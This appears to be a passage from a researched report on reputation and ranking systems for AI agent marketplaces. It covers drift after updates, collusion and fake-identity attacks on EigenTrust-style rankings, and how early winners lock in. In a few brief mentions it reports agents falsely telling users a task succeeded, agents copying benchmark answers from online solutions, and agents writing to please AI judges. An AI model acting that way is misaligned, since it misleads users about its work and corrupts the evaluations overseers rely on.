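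A registry would have the same trouble. It would need about 1,800 results from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 87 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Some changes affect only some requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16 percent of requests. Two clients could therefore use the same agent in the same hour and honestly report different results.

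A model's performance also depends on the company that runs it. Gao and colleagues compared 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found scores from 41.5 to 51.0 percent on a mathematics competition. Six of the endpoints ran a compressed version, which averaged nine points below the rest.

Small setup errors can do far more damage. In a test described in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the model Kimi K2 made 218 valid tool calls when run on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, compared with 1,286 on its developer's own service. The main cause was a faulty template for formatting conversations, and fixing it raised the number to about 1,000. The developer, Moonshot AI, reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that differences between its own service and other hosts are widespread. Moonshot has a commercial interest in that finding, but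 it has published most of its tests so others can run them.

An agent can even fail because it did not change when its tools did. *Experience Rot* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has learned to list a meeting's participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service renames the field "guests", but the agent keeps using the old name even though the new tool definition lists the new one. The service accepts the request and stores a meeting without participants, and the agent tells the user that it succeeded. After changes like this, which produce no error message, agents with earlier experience failed at most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. A track record could also count these failures as successes until someone notices the error.

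### What should a record attach to?

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured hosted open-weight models and concluded that a client is really choosing a combination of provider, model, task and time. Averaging over tasks can hide what a provider is good at, and averaging over time can hide a decline. For an agent, the combination should also include its prompt, tools and memory, which together with the model make up its configuration.

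A registry can store the version, configuration, host and operator with every result and let each selector decide which results to group, so it doesn't have to choose one grouping in advance. A selector can use results from the same configuration to predict how an agent will perform, and the operator's full history to deter misconduct.

All this depends on knowing when an agent has changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers, and none lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one used in its published tests. The hosting company Replicate comes closest, by labeling each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files that changes whenever they do. An agent's developer could publish a hash of the prompt and tool list without revealing them, though outsiders would have to trust that the agent really uses those files. A hash also doesn't show how large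 a change is, because correcting a typo alters it as completely as replacing the model.

To find out how much an update matters, the operator or registry can run the old and new versions on the same requests. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines drift as

drift = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where x is a request and g is the outcome that a version produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. If the outcomes are success and failure, drift also limits how far the success rate can have moved. An update that flips the outcome on 4 percent of jobs cannot have changed the success rate on those jobs by more than 4 points.

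The selector can then carry the old record over, discount it or reset it. The table shows how each choice affects agent A, which succeeded in 180 of 200 jobs, if newcomers start at Beta(8,2).

| Treatment of A's old results | Right after the update | After 18 successes in 20 new jobs | After 12 successes in 20 new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry over in full | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.870 |
| Count at one tenth | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.760 |
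| Reset | 0.800 | 0.867 | 0.667 |

If the update has broken A, carrying the record over still gives A a score of 0.87 after it fails eight of 20 jobs. Resetting the record reveals the problem sooner, but it also gives A a newcomer's score after a harmless update, and A may then lose its customers before it can do those 20 jobs. A developer who expects this has a reason to delay a security fix.

Discounting the old record is the best default of the three, and the size of the discount should depend on the measured drift. Nearly all of the record should count if drift is close to zero, but very little should if the developer has swapped the model and a third of the outcomes differ. Unlike the time decay described earlier, this rule doesn't discount an old record as long as the agent stays the same. Gatta and colleagues model misconduct as an event that can lower an agent's score without reducing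 the amount of evidence behind it. An ordinary update should instead reduce the evidence and leave the score about the same.

### The same task, a different result

An agent can also succeed at a task once and fail it the next time without having been updated. Suppose agents F and G both succeed 90 percent of the time. F always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth, while G has a 90 percent chance at every task. If each does every task twice, F's outcomes never change, but G's differ on 18 percent of tasks. An operator measuring drift should therefore first run the old version twice and compare the outcomes, or G will seem to have changed when it hasn't.

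Over five attempts, F succeeds every time on 90 percent of tasks, and G does so on only 59 percent. But G will almost certainly succeed at least once on any given task, so a client that can check the results and try again should prefer G. A client with the same jobs every month may prefer F, because it can learn which jobs F fails and send them elsewhere. If A's 200 results came from 200 different invoices, they can't show whether A is more like F or G, because telling the two apart takes repeated attempts at the same invoice.

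Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes such measurements for 15 agents. Each agent attempted every task five times on GAIA and on τ-bench, a customer service simulation. The tracker computes outcome consistency as the average of (2p−1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With many attempts, F would score 1 and G 0.64.

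The 15 agents currently range from 0.55 to 0.87. Five of them show why consistency needs to be read alongside average success.

| Average success | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 |
| 79.0% | 0.87 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 |

The two agents in the middle succeed about equally often but differ widely in consistency. The last agent scores well on consistency largely because it fails consistently. Rabanser and colleagues, who built the tracker, found that average success rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while a broader reliability score that includes consistency improved only a little. Their evidence comes from two benchmarks, and the newest model they tested dates from May 2026, so the latest agents may behave differently.

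Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also lowered the agents' success rates, to between 76 and 96 percent of the original figure depending on the agent. An agent's good record with one client may therefore partly reflect how that client writes its requests.

### Routine records and rare jobs

Suppose A has never sent a payment to the wrong account in its 200 jobs. By a standard rule of thumb, if an error hasn't occurred in n jobs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A could therefore misdirect up to about 1.5 percent of payments. If each mistake costs $100,000, the expected loss is up to $1,500 per job. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 jobs without a misdirected payment.

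An average can hide rare catastrophes. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would have an excellent average, which is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's public reputation from the trust a client requires for a particular job. An agent with a high reputation can still fall short of what a high-stakes job demands.

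Chishti and Oyinloye propose a separate reputation card for each type of work to handle such cases. Each entry records the agent, the task, the outcome, the time, how somebody checked the result, how strong that check was, and whether anyone later disputed or reversed the verdict. They rank automated code scans as the weakest check, test runs as stronger, and review by experts trying to break the result as the strongest. A client can then ask how many of an agent's security audits have passed expert review.

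In their example of a $10 million audit, the agent with 500 debugging jobs has also done ten security audits, but only automated scanners checked them. The client can turn the agent down or demand a larger deposit. The agent can still qualify over time by doing less risky audits under expert review.

The main difficulty is that rare work adds few entries to a track record. The winning agent's 85 percent success over 30 audits is compatible with a true rate of about 70 to 93 percent. Ranking the checks also doesn't settle how many scanned audits should count as much as one expert-reviewed audit, which Chishti and Oyinloye leave open. An agent can still fill its security card with easy audits unless the card records their difficulty.

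Tests can supply some of the missing evidence. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market that keeps a separate reputation for each agent on each type of task, and updates it after benchmark tests as well as paid jobs. A registry could also update reputations after staged emergencies, such as a forged invoice that asks for payment to a new account. The registry would have to replace the tests regularly, because agents can find the answers. Princeton found agents in its GAIA runs going straight to online copies of the solutions, and had to block the sites.

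## Whose reports count, and how are they combined?

Agent A's 180 successes are in a registry only because somebody reported them. The formulas so far assume that such reports are accurate. A registry that accepts reports from strangers also needs a rule for how much each one counts, and any such rule gives some parties more influence than others over which agents get work.

### Who can report a result

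| Reporter | What it can see | Why its report may be false or missing |
|---|---|---|
| The client | Whether the work was useful, how long it took, what it cost | Reporting takes effort and mostly helps others; the client may be the agent's ally or rival |
| The agent itself | How many jobs it received and what it did | It profits from a good record |
| A payment record | Who paid whom, how much and when | A client pays the same for bad work, and an agent's owner can pay it from another account |
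| An AI judge | The request and the output it receives | It can miss errors that only outside facts reveal, and agents can learn to write for the judge |
| An outside validator | Whatever it checks, from a quick rerun to an expert review | Thorough checks are expensive, and the validator may live on fees from the agents |

Clients usually know most about the outcome, but they have good reasons not to report it. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, point out that a client can benefit from other people's reports without filing any. An honest client may also expect its competitors to lie, and a newcomer may think nobody will take notice of its reports yet. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, treat lack of effort or honesty in giving feedback as a strategic threat, alongside whitewashing and Sybil identities.

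Missing reports bias an agent's track record when clients' likelihood of reporting depends on the outcome. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time. If clients report 20 percent of its successes and 80 percent of its failures, the registry will show a success rate of 69 percent. If they instead report 50 percent of its successes and 10 percent of its failures, it will show 98 percent. Every report is true in both cases, and collecting more reports at the same rates doesn't remove the bias.

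### EigenTrust

A registry could give more weight to reports from participants who have earned good reports. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina developed a way to do this for file-sharing networks, where attackers were spreading fake files. They assumed that participants who supply good files are also likely to report honestly.

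1. **Count.** Participant i subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with participant j from its satisfactory ones. The result is s_ij.
2. **Normalise.** Negative results become zero, and i divides each remaining result by their total, so c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0). Each participant therefore has exactly one unit of trust to share out, however many ratings it files.
3. **Multiply repeatedly.** Everyone starts with some global trust, t. In each round, j's new trust is Σ_i c_ij × t_i, the sum of what the others pass to it. The rounds continue until the numbers settle.

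Suppose four agents, W, X, Y and Z, hire each other. W has hired X for nine good jobs and one bad one, a balance of 8, and Y for three good jobs and one bad one, a balance of 2. W therefore gives 0.8 of its trust to X and 0.2 to Y. X has hired only W and was satisfied, so it gives all its trust to W. Y and Z secretly have the same owner and praise only each other.

All four start with 0.25. In the first round, Y receives a fifth of W's trust (0.05) and all of Z's (0.25), for a total of 0.30. Some of W's trust passes to Y in every round, and none comes back, so Y and Z eventually hold all the trust.

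To prevent this, EigenTrust designates some participants as trusted in advance. It changes the third step to

new t_j = (1−a) × Σ_i c_ij × t_i + a × p_j

where a is the fraction of all trust that returns to the pre-trusted participants in each round, and p_j is j's share of that fraction. Here W is the only pre-trusted agent and a is 0.2.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
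| Round 1, nobody pre-trusted | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Final, nobody pre-trusted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Round 1, W pre-trusted | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Final, W pre-trusted | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Pre-trust limits the collusion but doesn't eliminate it. If Y had praised nobody, EigenTrust would have returned Y's trust to W, and Y would have ended with 0.09. Because Y and Z praised each other, Y's owner holds 0.33 instead. If Y hadn't done some good work for W, Y and Z would both have ended with zero.

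Kamvar and colleagues call pre-trusted participants essential to EigenTrust. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, because the method suffers if one of them joins a colluding group. In simulations where 40 percent of participants were malicious and colluding, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87 percent to about 10 percent. Honest mistakes alone would have made 5 percent of downloads fake.

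The attackers did better when they split up the work, with some supplying only genuine files and using the trust they earned to vouch for others that supplied only fakes. They then had to supply about 400 genuine files to get 5,000 fakes into circulation, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker supplied both. Nobody had a reason to rate the vouching accounts poorly, because their files were genuine. The assumption that good suppliers are honest reporters fails here, and it could also fail for an AI agent that checks invoices well and recommends its owner's other agents.

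Normalisation also discards information. A participant with a terrible record and one with no record both get zero, which is bad for agent C. Kamvar and colleagues therefore reserved a 10 percent chance of selection for participants with zero trust. They noted that an attacker with thousands of new identities could crowd honest newcomers out of that reserve, and proposed making new identities harder to create.

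### DOVIS and AgentRank-UC

EigenTrust requires information about who has dealt with whom, and for AI agents most of that information is private. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose a reporting protocol, DOVIS, to collect it, and a ranking method, AgentRank-UC, that uses the reports. At the end of each period, a client files one signed report for each agent and type of task. The report gives the number of calls and successes, and totals for quality, response time, cost and risk. It also identifies the period, client, agent, task and format version, but leaves out the requests and answers.

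The agent can separately confirm how many calls it received. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest hourly reports within a marketplace and daily reports across open networks. They also suggest that evidence lose half its weight in one to seven days.

In each period, the operator audits a random 1 to 5 percent of the combinations of client, agent and task. If it audits 1 percent every hour, it has an 82 percent chance of checking any given combination at least once in a week. Clients that fail an audit lose influence or visibility, or face suspension.

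Auditors can compare the client's count of calls with the agent's, check coded identifiers of individual calls, or require proof from secure hardware. The first two methods can expose invented calls, but they can't show whether a real call produced good work. A client and an agent with the same owner can also agree on their numbers in advance, which makes coordinated false reports much harder for these audits to catch than careless ones.

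AgentRank-UC builds two graphs from the reports. In the usage graph, the link from client i to agent j has a weight N, the number of calls after fading. In the competence graph, the same link has the weight

N × ln(1 + e^u)

where u = θ₁ × ln(p/(1−p)) − θ₂ × ln(1+latency) − θ₃ × ln(1+cost) − θ₄ × risk + θ₅ × quality. Here p is the agent's success rate for that client, smoothed with a Beta prior, and the operator sets the five θ values. The method adds up these weights over task types, then normalises each client's links to sum to one.

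It then runs the repeated multiplication on each graph, giving every agent a usage score x and a competence score y. In each round, a fraction α of the usage score follows the links and the rest goes to agents according to a default prior, v. Competence has its own fraction, β, and its own prior, w. The final score is proportional to

x^b × y^(1−b)

where b, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Multiplying the scores penalises an agent that is strong on only one of them.

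The priors can be equal for all agents, or higher for those with verified identities or good test results. Either way, every newcomer gets some visibility. With 100 agents, equal priors and α = 0.85, a new agent's usage score is at least 0.0015, or 15 percent of the average. In one simulation, a capable newcomer rose gradually under equal priors and sooner under a prior that favoured newcomers.

Reports from a newcomer count for little at first. Their influence grows over several periods, or faster if the newcomer puts down a stake or proves what software it runs. The newcomer can therefore appear in the ranking right away without much power over other agents' positions.

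### Does counting usage reward popularity?

AgentRank-UC counts usage twice, because the number of calls, N, also multiplies the competence weight. Suppose a client made 90 calls to an agent that succeeds half the time and 10 calls to one that succeeds 90 percent of the time. If θ₁ is 1 and we ignore everything but success, the competence weights are 62 and 23. The less reliable agent gets 73 percent of that client's competence endorsement because the client called it nine times as often.

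Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested the method with simulated agents, typically 100 of them doing three types of task. In one experiment, five to ten colluding agents of mediocre ability kept calling each other. The table averages the results over the three types.

| Ranking method | Share of total score held by colluding agents | True ability of the ten top-ranked other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 0.16 | 0.80 |
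| Usage and competence | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Competence only | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Plain success rate | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The combination beat usage alone, but removing usage gave better results, and a plain success rate did best. The simulation favored the plain success rate because results were plentiful and an agent's ability didn't depend on who hired it. Krishanamachari and Rajesh regard it as an ideal that open networks can't reach, because reports there would be sparse, late and sometimes false. The simulation drew every reported outcome from the agent's true ability, and the colluding agents inflated their traffic without lying about their successes, so it didn't test how the method handles false reports.

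The paper also proves that if colluding agents hold a share v_S of the prior, their combined usage score can't exceed α + (1−α) × v_S. With α = 0.85 and v_S = 0.1, the limit is 0.865, which is too high to offer much protection.

The weight on usage, b, should be close to zero unless an operator can show that usage improves its forecasts. The number of calls already affects the Beta estimate, where it properly measures confidence, and counting it again as merit rewards an agent for having been chosen. Clients that keep returning to an agent may know something that their reports leave out, but clients also return out of habit or because a ranking sent them. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest that giving usage a small weight can steady the ranking when reports are noisy.

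### Payments as endorsements

Payments cost more to fake than reports do. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, propose TraceRank, which treats a payment over x402 as an endorsement by the payer. In their example, a scam promising free tokens attracts 10,000 new accounts that pay $1 each, while 50 established traders pay a background-check service $5,000 in total. The scam ranks higher by both number of payments and money received.

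TraceRank first gives each account a seed score based on outside evidence, such as trading results, social media standing or attestations from an ERC-8004 registry. Accounts without such evidence get zero. A service's score is its own seed plus α times the weighted average of its payers' scores. Each payment is weighted by ln(1 + dollars), and the weight shrinks as the payment ages. If a scam's payers all have scores of zero, they add nothing to its score, however many there are. To answer a search, the system multiplies each service's score by how closely its description matches the request.

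Averaging has side effects that Shi and Joo don't discuss. A service with one reputable payer scores as high as a service with 50 equally reputable ones. Payments from unknown accounts also pull the average down. If the 50 traders paid $100 each, a rival could halve the background-check service's score by sending it 333 payments of $1 from new accounts. Honest customers with new accounts would also lower the score, without meaning to. Adding up endorsements instead of averaging them would remove this problem but again favour services with many customers.

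Shi and Joo give the formulas for TraceRank and the worked example but report no tests, and they leave comparisons with other search methods to future work. An x402 payment also settles before or as the client receives the answer, so it shows that the client expected good work, not that it got any. A second payment from the same client would be better evidence that the work was good.

### Established clients choose who rises

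All three methods give some reports more weight because of who filed them, which gives established parties power over newcomers. In the four-agent example, suppose a new agent earns a tenth of one client's trust. The newcomer directly gains 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about 0.033, if the client is W, which is almost three times the 0.012 or so it would gain from the same work for Z. Under TraceRank, a newcomer gains no reputation from working for a client that has no seed and no reputable payers of its own.

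This matters more because the influential clients may compete with the agents they hire. Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, worked out the best way to cheat under PageRank, the web-ranking method that EigenTrust resembles. The cheating agent withdraws all its praise for others, creates as many fake identities as it can, and exchanges praise with them. Praising others passes on score that the agent and its fake identities could have kept. An established agent that honestly reports a newcomer's good work may therefore raise a rival's score and lower its own.

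### What Cheng and Friedman proved

Treating everyone alike and letting the reports decide leaves a reputation system open to fake identities. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric, non-trivial reputation function is sybilproof.

A function is *symmetric* if an agent's score depends only on the pattern of reports, not on who the agents are. It is *non-trivial* if the reports affect the scores, and *sybilproof* if no agent can gain by creating fake identities.

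Suppose the lowest-ranked agent creates a fake twin of every participant and has the twins rate each other exactly as the real participants do. The top agent's twin is now in the same position as the top agent, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. The lowest-ranked agent therefore controls an identity that ties for first place, and it didn't have to deceive any clients to get it.

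The theorem assumes that the set of reports is fixed and that anyone can create identities freely. It shows that a way to cheat exists, but not how often agents will use it or how much they would gain. Requiring a deposit or an identity check for each account can make the twins too expensive to create. The theorem also doesn't apply to scores that treat some participants as special.

The theorem applies to Cairn's published formula because it adds up ratings regardless of who gave them. It also applies to AgentRank-UC with equal priors, the default in its simulations, unless the operator adds identity checks. It doesn't apply to EigenTrust with pre-trusted participants or TraceRank with seeds, but Y and Z showed that this doesn't make them safe.

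An attacker can copy any pattern of reports, so a system usually needs a trusted starting point to resist fakes. To tell the real top agent from a fake with the same pattern of reports, it needs information the attacker can't copy, such as a list of known participants or a client's own experience.

### Many starting points instead of one

The theorem doesn't require everyone to start from the same list. DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu (2008), in *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that using a single score for all users is the underlying mistake. In their simplest alternative, a client trusts an agent if a chain of sufficiently good ratings leads from the client to that agent. Agents outside the chain can't gain trust, however many fakes they create, because nobody inside has vouched for them. The disagreement with Cheng and Friedman, which DeFigueiredo and colleagues present as a contradiction,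 is mostly about definitions. A score that depends on who is asking isn't symmetric in Cheng and Friedman's sense, and they gave conditions under which such scores are sybilproof.

The chain's weakness is that if W gives Y a good enough rating, W also trusts everyone Y vouches for, including Z and any number of other fakes. Liu and colleagues use a graded version, in which an agent's score is the chance that a random walk ever reaches it. The walk starts at the client and follows recommendations at random, with a 20 percent chance of stopping before each step. When the walk starts at W, X scores 0.64, Y 0.33 and Z 0.26.

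Y can't raise its own score by exchanging praise with Z, because the walk follows Y's recommendations only after it has reached Y. When walks start from randomly chosen participants instead, fakes help their owner because some walks start at them. If half of the walks start at fakes, the owner's score can rise from 0.10 to as much as 0.55.

A new client has no experience on which to base personal scores, but it could borrow a starting list from an auditor, a trade association or a group of similar clients. *Virtual Agent Economies* envisaged buyers who believe a credential only if they trust the marketplace behind it, and clients could choose lists the same way. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers some theoretical support, describing a protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once,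 even if their tastes are incompatible. Most clients would probably keep the marketplace's default list, so the marketplace would still have much of the power.

### Limiting each reporter's influence

A system can also limit how much any group of reporters can influence the result. In *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, Tran, Min and colleagues describe a method that uses a network of trust links between users. With high probability, it counts no more fake votes than there are links between the attacker's accounts and honest users, so an attacker with 10,000 accounts and three such links gets at most three votes.

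In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) propose a system in which reporters start with very little influence and earn more by being accurate. The system compares its predictions for a user before and after adding a reporter's rating with the rating that user later gives. The reporter gains influence if its rating improved the prediction and loses influence if it made the prediction worse. Reporters don't need to be well known, and one with a long history of bad ratings has no advantage over a newcomer.

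Resnick and Sami later proved, according to a summary by IGERT, a US research-training programme, that any recommender able to withstand n fake raters must in the worst case discard about log n of the information from each genuine rater. A simplified example shows where the logarithm comes from. To keep 1,000 fakes harmless, a recommender might start each rater at a thousandth of full influence. If every useful rating doubles a rater's influence, a genuine rater needs about ten useful ratings to reach full influence. Protecting against a million fakes raises that number to about 20.

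The loss therefore grows slowly with the size of the attack, but it mostly affects new reporters. If C's first ten clients are also new to the registry, honest reports of good work from all ten will hardly raise C's score.

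## Why do early winners stay ahead?

Even a registry that weighs its reports fairly receives them only about agents that somebody has hired. Each job makes an agent's score more accurate, and agents with good scores get more jobs. An agent with a bad score gets none, so a mistake in its score may never be corrected.

### One failed job

Suppose agent H succeeds at 80 percent of its jobs and agent J at 90 percent. A selector that doesn't know these rates tries each agent once, then always picks the one with the higher success rate so far.

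| Result of the first two jobs | Probability | What the selector does next |
|---|---|---|
| H fails, J succeeds | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | Uses J from then on |
| H succeeds, J fails | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | Uses H from then on |
| Both succeed | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | Breaks the tie and continues |
| Both fail | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | Breaks the tie and continues |

If J fails while H succeeds, J's success rate is zero and H's is 100 percent. H's rate will settle near 80 percent and can't fall to zero, because H already has one success. J's rate can't rise without another job. The selector therefore never picks J again and loses 0.1 successes per job, or 1,000 over 10,000 jobs.

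The true risk is higher than 8 percent because ties can end the same way. Suppose both agents succeed at first, a coin toss gives J the next job, and J fails it. J's rate is now 50 percent, and H has a 75 percent chance of staying above that for good. This sequence alone adds 2.7 percentage points.

If an agent's first jobs go better than its ability warrants, it gets more work, and the new results bring its success rate down to its true level. But when the selector underestimates an agent, it stops choosing that agent, so the estimate is never corrected. In a registry used by such selectors, busy agents would have accurate scores, but abandoned agents' scores would be too low on average, even though every recorded result is true.

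Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, prove that this can happen with any number of agents. In their example, one agent succeeds 75 percent of the time and all the others 25 percent. With two agents, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the better one fails its first job while the other succeeds. Each later job then yields, on average, half a success less than the better agent would achieve. The average loss therefore grows by at least 1/32 of a success with every job. Choi and colleagues chose the example to make the failure easy to prove, so it shows that choosing the highest average can go badly wrong, but not how often it does. A rule that keeps testing less-known agents can shrink the average loss per job towards zero.

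How much a prior helps depends on its strength. After H's success and J's failure, a uniform prior gives H a score of 0.67 and J a score of 0.33. J gets another job only if H's score drops below 0.33, and the chance of that is about 1 in 540. A Beta(8,2) prior gives them scores of 0.82 and 0.73, and the chance that H's score ever drops below J's is about 1 in 3.

Forgetting can also give J another chance if idle scores drift towards the market average, as Jøsang and Haller's do. In a market that averages 80 percent, J's score would return to about 0.8, and J would get another job the next time H had a run of failures. Cairn's idle scores drift to 0.5, which would leave J behind H.

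Sharing records makes J's future depend more on luck. If 100 clients each tried both agents and kept their own records, about eight would abandon J right away, and J could still win most of the others. If all 100 relied on one shared record of the first two jobs, there would be an 8 percent chance that they all abandoned J. The expected loss per client from that first failure is the same either way, but with a shared record, J's developer could lose the whole market because of one failed invoice.

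### Minimum scores

A selector that refuses any agent below a minimum score can stop getting evidence about that agent even when no rival looks better. Chard and colleagues simulated this with Cairn's scoring rule. They made some agents always give wrong answers and tested whether the scores would identify them. The table gives the F1 score, a standard measure of detection that runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of flagged agents that were bad with the share of bad agents that were flagged.

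| How agents chose whom to hire | F1 for detecting bad agents |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With a probability proportional to the score | 0.94 |
| Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

Under random choice, the bad agents kept getting work, so their failures accumulated. Under the hard minimum, they got no more work after their first failures, so there was no further evidence about them. In this simulation, a single full-weight rating gives a confidence of 0.17, so an agent with one failed job misses both limits. An agent with one successful job or no ratings also misses the confidence limit.

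Clients may be unharmed even when the F1 is 0.07, because an agent that nobody hires does no damage, and they may not care whether the registry has proved that it is bad. Random choice got its perfect F1 by letting the bad agents give more wrong answers. The minimum is a problem for good agents because one that fails its first job looks exactly like a bad agent and has no way to show the difference. The F1 figures cover only the bad agents, so they don't measure how many good ones the minimum shut out.

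Some proposed protocols would apply a minimum trust score to every search. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one through which privately owned agents find and help each other. An agent removes every candidate below the minimum before ranking the rest for a task. The protocol also lowers a candidate's score when evidence is incomplete, halving it if nobody has verified the candidate's connection and multiplying it by 0.3 if the only evidence is a directory entry that other agents have passed along. If the minimum were 0.4, a newcomer known only from such an entry would be removed even if its score were perfect before the discount. Good work couldn't compensate, because quality affects only the order of the candidates that pass.

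AEP lets a newcomer remove the discount without completing a task, by exchanging signed messages with another agent to verify their connection. The trust score still depends on how other agents have assessed earlier dealings. The ranking formula multiplies a candidate's relevance by a number between 0.7 and 1, depending on its quality record, and leaves the relevance unchanged if there is no record. An unrated newcomer that passes the minimum can therefore rank slightly above an equally relevant agent with a very good record.

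Wang and colleagues have evidence that exclusion protects clients. In a test where 40 percent of agents were malicious, the rate at which AEP agents contacted them fell from 50 percent early on to zero later. Contact would also have ended with any good agent that dropped below the minimum by mistake, and measuring malicious contacts would not have revealed the error.

### Scores that grow with volume

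A score can also penalise newcomers without any minimum. Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, proposes a standard for marketplaces that scores agents from 0 to 1,000 on their last 90 days of work. Stone works for a company called SwarmSync.AI, and the proposal is an individual draft that expired in September 2026. The formula is, apart from rounding,

score = 400 × r₁ × min(1, n₁/100) + 600 × r₂ × min(1, n₂/50)

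where r₁ is the success rate on n₁ verified browser tasks and r₂ is the success rate on n₂ paid transactions. Applying it to four invented records shows the effect of volume.

| Agent | Browser tasks | Paid transactions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer without failures | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 160 |
| Established agent that fails half the time | 50 of 100 | 25 of 50 | 500 |
| Established agent that succeeds 80% of the time | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 | 800 |
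| The same agent after losing half its customers | 40 of 50 | 20 of 25 | 400 |

The flawless newcomer scores less than a third as much as an agent that fails half its jobs. The agent that loses half its customers also loses half its score, even though it is as reliable as before. A marketplace that ranked agents by this score would send that agent even less work.

Stone scales SwarmScore's scores by volume so that one lucky success can't outrank a long, good record. The aim is sensible, but SwarmScore pulls short records towards zero, whereas the Beta model pulls them towards an average. As a result, a client looking at a SwarmScore of 160 can't tell whether the agent is new or bad. The draft's lowest tier also groups the two together, covering any agent that is "Unproven, unreliable, or new". An agent that never fails needs at least 92 jobs within 90 days to leave this tier. Meanwhile, the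 marketplace holds back more of the agent's pay until delivery. It withholds all of the pay at a score of zero, compared with about 44 percent at 700.

### What popularity does to human choices

A marketplace that shows how often clients have hired each agent gives early winners another advantage. The best evidence on this comes from people choosing music. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

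Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar participants, so a song's quality can't explain why it became a hit in one world and a flop in another.

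Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. A song's market share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the page. Quality still mattered. The songs that did best without counts rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

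Wrong counts can have lasting effects too. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed the true popularity ranking of songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though not for the market as a whole.

These results carry over to AI agents only in part. Hiring an agent more often doesn't raise its success rate, so a ranking by success rate is less self-reinforcing than a ranking by downloads. The music experiments apply most directly to scores that reward use itself, such as SwarmScore or the usage half of AgentRank-UC. However, participants could listen to a song before downloading it, while a client usually has to hire an agent to find out how good it is, so the client has less private information to weigh against the crowd's choice.

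One measurement suggests that an AI agent's popularity can be almost useless as a guide to its quality. Chard and colleagues had an AI judge rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. The correlation between an agent's average rating and its karma, the platform's popularity score, was 0.02. Three comments give a noisy measure of an agent's quality, which lowers the correlation somewhat, and writing good comments is a different skill from doing paid work.

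*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) found that early attention also attracts more work inside teams of AI agents. Across more than 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents, claims that other agents took up early drew more follow-up work, and a small group of agents ended up doing much of the reasoning. The effect was stronger in larger teams. All the agents used the same model, instructions and tools, so the busy ones had no advantage in ability. Some had an advantage in position, because several of the team structures routed work through a hub or a hierarchy.

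### Do AI selectors explore on their own?

An AI model acting as the selector could give J another job because J has done only one. Choi and colleagues tested whether models do this by asking a model to delegate simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Before each choice, the model saw how many questions each peer had received and how many it had answered correctly. The prompt also included a warning that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored.

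Choi and colleagues ran the 50-round test 30 times with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All three tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and send it nearly every question after that. In some runs they settled on the worse peer. GPT-5 experimented more than the other two, but it also often committed early.

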